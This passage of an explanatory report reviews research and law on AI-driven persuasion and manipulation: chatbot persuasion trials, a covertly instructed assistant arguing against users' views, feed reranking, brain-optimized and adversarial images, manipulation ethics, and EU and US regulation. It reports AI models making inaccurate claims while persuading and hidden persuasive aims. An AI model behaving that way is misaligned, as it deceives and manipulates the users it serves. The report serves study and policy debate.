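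Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked about as well, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Across prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

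Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, even when the models had a person's initial opinion, reasons, age and politics. Tailoring images to the individual also brought little or no gain when Gu and colleagues tried to drive the face area. In both cases, most of the effect seems to come from content that works on most people.

Researchers have found smaller effects in national elections. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale in the US experiment. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by almost 15 points. Persuasion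 fell by more than half when the models couldn't use facts and evidence. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Better than experts, but fading

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more.

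The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later (median ten) and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of about 2 points ten months after one 14-minute conversation is still impressive, and the follow-up was far longer than any in the experiments on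 images aimed at the brain.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

All of these people agreed to a conversation about a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot during ordinary use. The researchers built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some assistants had instructions to argue against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally, as it easily can in conversations about jobs or money.

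The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. People in another group used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The covert assistant had little effect partly because it rarely brought up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But even among people who received a covert argument, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The passages that named basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

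Timing exaggerates the contrast because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving one was 0.14, about two fifths of the open effect. They caution that this subgroup depends on how people behaved during the experiment, so the figure isn't a clean causal estimate.

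Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in experiments haven't appeared in the real world. The covert experiment suggests this is because few everyday conversations give an AI system time to make a sustained case. A company willing to risk detection could try harder to persuade users than the experiment's researchers did.

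### Changing the order of a feed

A platform can also influence people without writing anything, by moving other people's posts up or down. Each post still carries a message, but the platform decides which ones people are likely to see.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether changing the order of posts on X affects how people feel about the other political party. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions. Moving these posts down made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel about 2 points colder.

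Broader changes to feeds have had mixed results. In the seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved people towards more conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off didn't move them back, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the two parties. When Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, they found no significant change in polarization on either platform.

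These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi's team targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking, but it can leave many hostile posts or even add some.

### Comparing the effects

| What people encountered | What researchers measured | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden thirst words (Strahan and colleagues) | Amount of sweet drink consumed | Higher in thirsty people | Minutes later |
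| Hidden brand name (Smarandescu and Shimp) | Choice in a simulated store | Significant without a delay, none with one | After no added delay or 15 minutes |
| Open AI conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 12.9 points, then 1.9 | Immediately, then a median of 10 months later |
| Covert AI arguments (Velez and colleagues) | Attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | End of eight weeks |
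| Reordered X feed (Piccardi and colleagues) | Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 | About 2 points | End of a ten-day experiment |

These effects can't be ranked on one scale because drinking more Kool-Aid, supporting a policy and disliking a party are different outcomes with no common unit. Even points on two 100-point scales needn't be equivalent, because a 2-point change in a long-held feeling about a party may be harder to produce than a 10-point change in support for a policy that people have barely considered.

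The choice of units also affects how large a result looks. The open conversation in the basic income experiment had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 12% of the scale's length. Velez and colleagues also counted how many people would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, and by that measure the same conversation moved 21% of people in the intended direction. A newspaper could accurately report the result as either 12 or 21 points.

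Participants' exposure also differed. Everyone in the open AI experiments had a conversation, but the covert result includes the 40% who saw no argument. A fair comparison would randomly assign people from the same group to each method, ask them the same questions and check again months later.

### Has a brain-optimized stimulus changed a belief?

No published experiment appears to have changed a belief with a stimulus optimized on neural responses. Researchers using these stimuli measured brain activity or asked people what they saw, felt or remembered. None tested whether participants' belief in a claim about the world changed after they viewed an optimized stimulus.

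The closest case is the video about racial prejudice that researchers chose based on viewers' bodily responses, but any change in attitude could come from the video's message.

An altered image could still change a belief by serving as false evidence. If a small perturbation makes a toy in someone's hand look like a gun, viewers may conclude that the person was armed, but they would be inferring this from what they saw.

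### Why belief is a harder target

Researchers know roughly which brain areas to target to change what someone sees, because object recognition relies on a known pathway that is similar in most people. By contrast, a belief that an election was fair draws on language, memory, trust in institutions and feelings about the candidates, which involve many brain areas. Nobody has identified a pattern of activity that represents this belief in one person, let alone one shared across people. Personal memory is a particular problem because it involves the default mode network, where Tuckute and colleagues found almost no consistent response to sentences across readers.

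Prior knowledge also changes the effect of the same message. In the standard mathematics of belief,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a photograph is four times as likely to exist if a politician took a bribe as if they didn't. Someone who thought the chances were even goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance goes from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, or about 4%. Both drew a reasonable conclusion from the same picture. Real people don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a designer can't predict a change in belief from the stimulus alone. The shift was larger on the psychedelics proposal than in the presidential race, which fits this account, since most voters had heard far more about the candidates. However, the 15-point figure covers only sceptics, which makes the contrast look larger.

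Finally, people have time to check a belief. A voter who hears a surprising claim can look it up or ask a friend, while a participant who sees a picture for a fifth of a second must answer from that glimpse. Checking may help explain why the effects of AI conversations fade, although forgetting could produce the same decline.

Being able to check claims protects only people who do check them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones.

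## The argument that this is a manipulation risk, and the replies

Open conversations with AI have changed people's opinions, while no image designed to steer brain activity has been tested for that effect. But strong influence need not be manipulative. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of their damaged lungs may change that person's life by giving them a reason to quit.

Weak influence can also be manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, discuss a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They consider this plausibly manipulative, even if it changes only a few people's lunch, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias in how people choose. They add that a good enough result might still justify it.

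### What counts as manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately targets a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person couldn't easily discover. A subtly altered photograph could fit this definition, since a viewer who never sees the original has nothing to compare it with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, objects that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. That explanation doesn't fit a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

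Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers very little, because someone being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. But if it includes any influence that isn't rational, dressing up for a job interview also counts as manipulation.

A third group focuses on weakness or error. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. Robert Noggle has argued more recently that manipulation works by causing a mistake, which can be a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a choice against one's better judgment. By this standard, autoplay might manipulate a viewer who has decided to go to bed but keeps watching, but not one who is glad to see another episode.

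These ideas can be combined into a workable definition for optimized media, in which manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. The philosopher Thomas Douglas proposes a separate category, mental interference, which doesn't depend on secrecy. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), it covers actions that significantly alter someone's mental state through a process insensitive to reasons. Douglas's examples include subliminal images and loot boxes, the random prizes in computer games. A picture that reliably caused panic would probably count, but one that made an omelette look very slightly more like a cat probably wouldn't, because the change is too small.

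A platform might reply that it has to show some post first, so its choice can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of how cafeterias arrange food with the example of a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse a job applicant who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just as it closes.

### The argument in six premises

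The case that brain-optimized media are a new manipulation risk needs six things to be true.

1. Models can find stimuli with chosen neural effects. The evidence for this is strong in monkeys, where computed images drove single neurons past their usual maximum and shifted small groups in chosen directions. In people, researchers have mostly raised or lowered the average activity of whole regions, which is much less precise.
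2. Those effects change what people perceive, feel or choose. Altered images do change what people report seeing, but most of those images came from networks trained to name objects, not from models of the brain. The experiments that shifted neurons most precisely didn't measure what the monkeys saw. The evidence on feelings is thin, and there is almost none on choices outside the laboratory.
3. The effects transfer to people whom nobody has scanned. They do for broad targets, such as the face area, the language network or the category of an object. Nobody has shown this for a precise pattern across individual neurons, which have no exact counterparts in another brain.
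4. The effects survive ordinary viewing. This is doubtful. The largest changes in people's answers came from pictures that appeared for less than a second. When people could look for as long as they liked, the faintest changes produced the intended choice about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.
5. People don't notice or resist. People miss the faintest changes in a brief glimpse, but the changes with the strongest effects tend to be visible. Researchers have barely tested resistance. People can make an upsetting picture less upsetting by reinterpreting it, but they have to want to.
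6. The method beats existing persuasion. Nothing yet supports this. Well-chosen photographs often worked as well as synthetic images, and no experiment has shown that a brain-optimized image changes an opinion at all.

A method could be manipulative even if it works no better than existing persuasion. So if only the last premise fails, the method is still wrong to use but adds little to the danger.

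The other five also have to hold for the same stimulus, but the evidence for them comes from different stimuli. The faint changes that shifted the activity of groups of neurons were designed for one monkey and tested on that monkey. The sentences that drove language networks in new people were noticeably odd. The altered photographs that changed most people's answers often contained recognizable features of the new animal. Nobody has made a single stimulus that is precise, hard to notice and effective in everyday conditions on people it wasn't designed for.

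### Sohl-Dickstein's warning

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein helped run two of the experiments in which images designed to fool networks also biased people. In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called targeted manipulation one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He said he sometimes loses two hours to Twitter, even though its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. If a system could use his online history to generate live video, audio and text for his particular brain, he said, "I wouldn't stand a chance." He expected he would become as addicted or outraged as the system's owner wanted, or buy whatever soda it told him to.

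He offered adversarial images as a possible example of such control, not as proof. He showed the audience two versions of a picture, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". No pixel value had changed by more than 2 of the 255 brightness levels. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the cat version, or a split of roughly 60 to 40. The experiment he then described found a bias of only 2 to 3 percentage points. The experiment is the better guide, because one pair of pictures can be unusually effective and people in an audience can see each other's hands.

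But the small effect doesn't refute him. The researchers designed those pictures to fool networks, without any feedback from people. A search guided by people's reactions might find weak points that networks don't share. Images designed on better models, known as robust networks, have already had a much larger effect, leading people to choose the intended animal 60% of the time. He is also warning about a system that combines several media and keeps learning about one person for months, which no experiment with still pictures can rule out.

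Veerabadran and colleagues also argue that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population, and that software can alter any number of pictures automatically.

A reliable effect isn't necessarily a large one. People in those experiments compared two versions of the same photograph, so they had little besides the faint alteration to guide their choice. A voter comparing two candidates knows their parties, their records and what friends think of them. A 2-point bias between two pictures of an omelette could therefore shrink to far less between two candidates.

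The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes a similar warning from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. TikTok has to choose from videos people have already made, but neural networks such as Google's Veo 3 can generate new ones. Karpathy argues that a company could therefore use gradients to optimize videos directly for watch time, ad clicks or even how much viewers' pupils widen.

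This leaves out a difficult step, because a computer can calculate how a change inside the generator will alter each pixel, but not how much longer a person will then watch. For that, it needs a model of the viewer, and such models can be badly wrong. One advertising model's top-ranked option finished 43rd out of 50 with real users. Karpathy's other suggestion avoids this problem by having people or AI systems repeatedly rewrite the prompts and keep whatever works, which he thinks may be powerful enough by itself. The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and predicts videos 10 or 100 times as addictive as today's, but offers no measurements to support those numbers.

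### Why human judgment might have similar failures

Sohl-Dickstein's comparison between brains and networks has some theoretical support. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that adversarial examples aren't specific to machines, since camouflage and disguises fool people. It treats them as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it. For example, a confident manner may be a fair sign that someone knows a subject, but it stops being one when salespeople learn to sound confident about everything.

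Veerabadran and colleagues cite a more formal argument by Ford and colleagues. If a person or machine makes some mistakes on pictures with random noise, a small, well-chosen change to a picture should also cause a mistake, because a picture with a very large number of pixel values can be changed in so many ways. People do make mistakes on noisy pictures, so they should have adversarial examples too. But this doesn't mean that people and networks make the same mistakes, or that anyone can find the changes that would fool people.

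The same reasoning could apply to arguments. A system rewarded for convincing people might learn to produce arguments that are convincing but wrong. Early signs of this appeared in the chatbot experiments, where telling GPT-4o to concentrate on facts made it more persuasive but less accurate.

### The skeptical case

Skeptics can point out that networks are far easier to fool than people, for reasons that probably won't go away. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four reasons. People learn from a much richer world than a collection of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, see scenes as solid things at different distances, and have many feedback connections in their visual areas. Researchers have found that networks also become harder to fool when they get more training data, several tasks, a sense of depth or feedback connections.

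People's brains also respond differently to the same picture, so an image designed for the average brain may work poorly on many viewers. Tailoring images to individuals has so far added little.

Outside the laboratory, people look away, put down their phones, talk to others and hear opposing views. If rival campaigns both used the technique, their effects would partly cancel out.

Earlier fears about persuasion have often been exaggerated. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips's 1997 review gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do. The entry also calls the popular picture of subliminal advertising "almost certainly wildly exaggerated".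 More recently, the covert chatbot barely changed its users' views on basic income, a weaker effect than many people would have feared.

This history is a good reason to demand evidence, but it's a weaker guide to the future. Sohl-Dickstein's fear depends on the ability to show every viewer a different film and change it as they watch, which an advertiser in 1958 didn't have.

The skeptics' best practical point is that a would-be manipulator would have little reason to start with brain scans, because clicks are cheaper to collect. A platform gets clicks for free whenever people use it, while each scan needs a volunteer and time in an expensive machine. But this is reassuring only about brain models, because a system that learns from clicks might find the same weaknesses in people.

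### Steering people with behavior alone

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a program that learned to steer people's choices without any brain data. Players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a happy or sad face showed whether they had won. Before each choice, the program set which squares would win. It was trained to make players prefer one of the squares, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each.

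1. The researchers trained a neural network on the choices of 484 earlier players until it could imitate how people respond to wins and losses.
2. The program practised against this simulated player and earned a reward each time the player chose the target.
3. The trained program then played against 157 new people and adjusted to each person's choices as the game went on.

These people chose the target 70% of the time. They might have been expected to choose it about half the time, since both squares offered the same number of wins.

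The program worked mainly by timing the wins. It used up many of the right square's wins on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, and saved those of the left square, the target, for turns when the player was likely to find them. If a player was choosing left nine times out of ten, they would miss a win behind the right square nine times out of ten, but it would still count towards the 25.

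This fits the definition of hidden influence well. Players saw the result of every choice but could not see how the program placed the wins. The program also worked on new people, which the argument about brain-optimized media depends on. However, it controlled everything players could learn about the two squares, and no advertiser has that much control over a shopper, though the designer of a game or app comes closer. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the same approach can serve good ends, and in a game about sharing money they trained one version to produce fair outcomes.

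So manipulation doesn't require a brain model. Such a model would help mainly when behavioral data is missing or misleading, such as before a film has an audience or when the aim is to change a feeling that people don't act on. But a system that learns from behavior finds only what affects the behavior it measures. A feed that learns from watch time gets better at keeping people watching, which may not change their minds.

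A system can exploit a weakness that nobody at the company knows about. Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, so they might not count this as manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk probably would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks manipulators disregard whether their method gives people reasons for what they do. A company that optimizes for clicks and never asks why people click fits that description closely.

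### Who has the means

Platforms are the best placed to manipulate people because they control what people see, record how each person responds and can change the screen immediately. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described an ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but didn't deny that it could. Platforms mostly don't know what people believe, or how they feel the next day. Manipulation could also lose them customers, since people who used the covert chatbot were less willing to recommend it.

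Advertisers have money and a clear goal, but they usually depend on platforms for audiences and data. Some also exaggerate their abilities. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to tailor advertisements to voters' personality traits, but its claim isn't evidence that they worked. In the large chatbot experiments, tailoring arguments to individuals added little.

A government could pay for years of brain scanning that no advertiser would fund, and some governments control broadcasters or can pressure platforms at home. Abroad, they usually have to use platforms they don't own. They may see how many people shared a post but not whether it changed anyone's vote, which gives them little feedback for optimizing the media.

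Headset makers could measure the body while controlling the picture. Eye tracking would be especially useful, because the precise image changes tested on monkeys depend on knowing where the viewer is looking. EEG and skin conductance are harder to use, and have so far guided searches for pictures weakly or not at all.

Companies may also collect brain data for other reasons. Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights* discusses employers who want to monitor workers' fatigue. A signal that shows whether a driver is falling asleep is little help in working out what would persuade that driver, but monitoring it would give a company years of recordings to learn from.

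The risk would be greater if one organization had all of these things. Meta comes close, since it runs Facebook and Instagram, sells headsets and built TRIBE v2. There appears to be no public evidence that it has used the model to choose or design what its users see. TRIBE v2 predicts an average brain response, not what a person will do, so Meta's records of what people watch and click would probably still be a better guide for that purpose.

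## Safeguards in law, on platforms and in software

To optimize media for their effect on people, someone has to collect people's responses, use them to choose or design content, and deliver that content to an audience. Safeguards can interrupt any of these steps or help detect harm afterwards. Most new laws about the brain deal with the first step, so they don't apply to systems that learn only from clicks.

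### Laws on neural data

Five US states now regulate neural data, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Colorado and California acted in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. States usually add neural data to the sensitive categories in an existing privacy law, according to Collins (2026) in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*.

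Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes the two laws most directly relevant to marketing. In Connecticut, a company needs consent to sell neural data or use it for targeted advertising. Montana requires express consent for several purposes, including marketing and research.

The definitions differ in which data they cover. Connecticut's includes information from measuring the central nervous system, so an EEG headband clearly counts. Colorado's law covers only data used to identify someone, as Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) points out, and an advertiser doesn't need to identify people to learn what excites them. Montana's includes the peripheral nerves but excludes information inferred from their physical effects, so it probably doesn't cover a wristband that measures sweating, although Valevicius and colleagues used the same signal to try to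 evolve frightening pictures.

There is no federal equivalent. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* reports that members of Congress have introduced bills, but none has passed. The best-known bill, the MIND Act of 2025, would mainly direct the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject. The federal health privacy law covers brain scans in medical care but not most consumer devices.

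Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* warns that a broad definition of neural data could cover almost anything that reveals a mental state. Consent rules could also make research slower and more expensive. But brain researchers already ask volunteers for consent, so the extra cost would fall mostly on reusing old recordings. Some added cost and delay is reasonable there, because a volunteer who agreed to a vision experiment hasn't necessarily agreed to have the recordings used to market soft drinks.

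Encoding models expose a more serious weakness in the laws in Colorado, California and Montana, which The Colorado Sun (2025) describes as protecting neural data rather than regulating the algorithms that use them. Meta trained its encoding model, TRIBE v2, on data from 25 people, and it makes predictions about other people's brain responses. If those 25 people consented, a company could use such a model to choose what ten million others see without collecting any neural data from them.

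### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Unlike the state laws, it also covers other data that can reveal a mental state. A guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples.

Paragraph 140 deals with recommender systems, nudging, neuromarketing and closed loops. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* summarizes what the text asks governments to do:

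- ban recommender systems from using neural data to manipulate people
- limit the role of such data in nudging, which means steering people's choices through how options appear
- ban marketing that relies on neurotechnology to reach people while they sleep
- set specific rules for neuromarketing.

The recommendation isn't legally binding, but it could serve as a model for legislation. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

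### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act goes beyond data and regulates how AI is used. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), which includes the amendments that took effect in July 2026. The article bans an AI system only if all of the following conditions are met.

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
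2. **Distortion.** The aim or effect is to materially distort behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. **Harm.** This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The July amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December. The amendments didn't weaken the manipulation ban, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that they rolled back nothing already in force.

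The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads these conditions, but they don't bind courts. According to DLA Piper (2025), they draw on EU consumer law to interpret "material distortion". They also exempt lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but is open about what the AI system is for and how it works.

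Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads part of the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm, which could leave well-meant manipulation legal. DLA Piper reads them as requiring no human intent to deceive, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban can apply when nobody meant to manipulate. The second reading fits the Act better, because the article covers systems with a distorting effect as well as those with a distorting objective, and the harm need only be likely. A system trained only to increase sales could therefore break the ban by discovering a manipulative technique that no employee had thought of.

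National authorities enforce Article 5. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million.

### A video advertisement tuned on predicted brain responses

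Suppose a company uses AI to make 10,000 versions of a 30-second advertisement for a chocolate bar. It scores them with an encoding model whose licence allows commercial use, then shows the public the version with the highest predicted response.

The technique probably isn't subliminal, because viewers can see and hear the whole advertisement even if they don't know how the company chose it. That would change if the winning version contained a hidden message. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes an example from the guidelines in which a video flashes words or images too quickly for viewers to consciously notice. A faint pattern across every frame could also qualify if viewers couldn't perceive it and it influenced them.

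An authority could argue instead that the advertisement is purposefully manipulative. Using a brain model wouldn't be enough to prove this, because the version it selected might simply be the funniest.

Distortion is harder to prove. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people buy the bar after seeing an ordinary advertisement, and 23 do after seeing the tuned one. An experiment would need roughly 37,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Even then, it would show only that the tuned advertisement sells more chocolate, as any effective advertisement would. To establish impaired judgment, investigators would need other evidence, such as buyers who misunderstood the price or kept buying after deciding to stop.

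The case would almost certainly fail the harm requirement, since an unwanted chocolate bar costs a few euros. The same method would be much riskier for an online casino that aimed its advertisements at people in debt. Large gambling losses are a significant financial harm, and Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit a person's economic situation in a harmful way.

Critics can fairly call "significant harm" vague and the burden of proof heavy. But a lower threshold, such as a ban on all hidden emotional influence, might catch film music. The Act's preamble states that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and it allows for lawful medical treatment. The medical allowance matters for therapies such as the decoded neurofeedback that Kasahara and colleagues describe, which works without patients knowing what their brain activity represents. The Act also exempts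 AI systems built solely for scientific research.

Better records would make violations easier to prove without widening the ban. If companies had to record the score a system maximized, the versions it rejected and the results of any tests on people, an investigator could see what the company was trying to achieve. A log showing that the casino's system learned to target viewers who had just lost money would be far stronger evidence than the finished advertisement.

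### How AI developers test for manipulation

Developers can test models for manipulative abilities before release, but they disagree about how much priority this deserves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for. The addition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. In April of that year, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and chosen to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

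The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the code by evaluating models, restricting their availability and fining providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

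The most direct test for manipulation by a model is a randomized experiment like those of Hackenburg and colleagues. Persuasion alone doesn't establish manipulation, so a good test also checks whether the model used false claims, threats or false urgency, and whether it did so without being told to. Asking participants for their views again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

No obvious score marks the point at which persuasion becomes dangerous, because a model that shifts people's views by 10 points might help them understand a vaccine or talk them out of taking one. Developers can still compare each new model with earlier ones and with human persuaders, which would reveal a sudden jump in persuasiveness. A larger gap is that conversation tests don't examine images or video designed for a particular viewer. A specialized encoding model such as TRIBE v2 probably falls outside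 the EU's rules for general-purpose models, even though it could guide a generator that those rules cover.

### Bans on subliminal advertising

Broadcasting laws dealt with hidden influence long before the AI Act. Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in advertising. In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 requires standards that prohibit influencing viewers' minds without their being fully aware of it. The US Federal Communications Commission declared in 1974 that subliminal broadcasts were against the public interest, after a television advertisement for a game flashed the words "Get it".

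The European directive doesn't require significant harm. If the chocolate advertisement contained a hidden "buy now", it could violate its advertising ban even though it probably wouldn't violate the AI Act.

These bans may prevent very little harm, because the evidence for subliminal persuasion is weak. They also place little burden on honest advertisers, who have no need for a message that nobody can see. An inspector can find a flashed word by stepping through the frames, much as software checks for dangerous flicker. A faint computed pattern would be harder to find because it could be spread across every frame. Comparing the broadcast with the original footage would expose it, but only if the advertiser had kept the original.

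### Addictive design in law and in court

Laws on addictive design target features that keep people using a product, so they can cover systems that learn only from behavior. Europe has no specific law of this kind yet. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" has appeared for the first time in the operative text of proposed EU legislation, in the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act.

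The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and neither Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader to design an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar rule already binds online platforms, but the new one would also cover ordinary shops and apps. It would apply even without significant harm, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

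The proposal is narrower on personalized advertising, where it would restrict advertisements based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data, such as health information. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalized advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on them does not include one. The casino that targets people in debt could therefore fall outside that article, depending on what data it used.

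The proposal would give users an off switch for addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The Netflix experiment supports this objection, because most participants disliked autoplay but had never used the existing setting to turn it off. The researchers had excluded anyone who had used the setting, so the study doesn't show how many people a switch helps.

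Turning autoplay off by default would help people who dislike it but put up with it. The roughly half who wanted it back would only have to turn it on once. The case for acting also depends on how much time people lose. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's estimate that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Any such estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted viewing.

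New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The technology industry has challenged California's law in court, arguing that ranking posts is protected speech.

Individuals have also sued. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the jury concluded Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July.

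Focusing on design helps plaintiffs because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A jury's decision about one person is limited evidence about others, since many things affect a teenager's mental health. If the verdict stands, the prospect of thousands of similar claims could still change how companies design their products.

### Filters that blur, compress or redraw images

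Software on a phone or headset could alter each picture slightly before showing it, which might destroy any pattern computed to steer the brain. This would require no proof of intent or harm.

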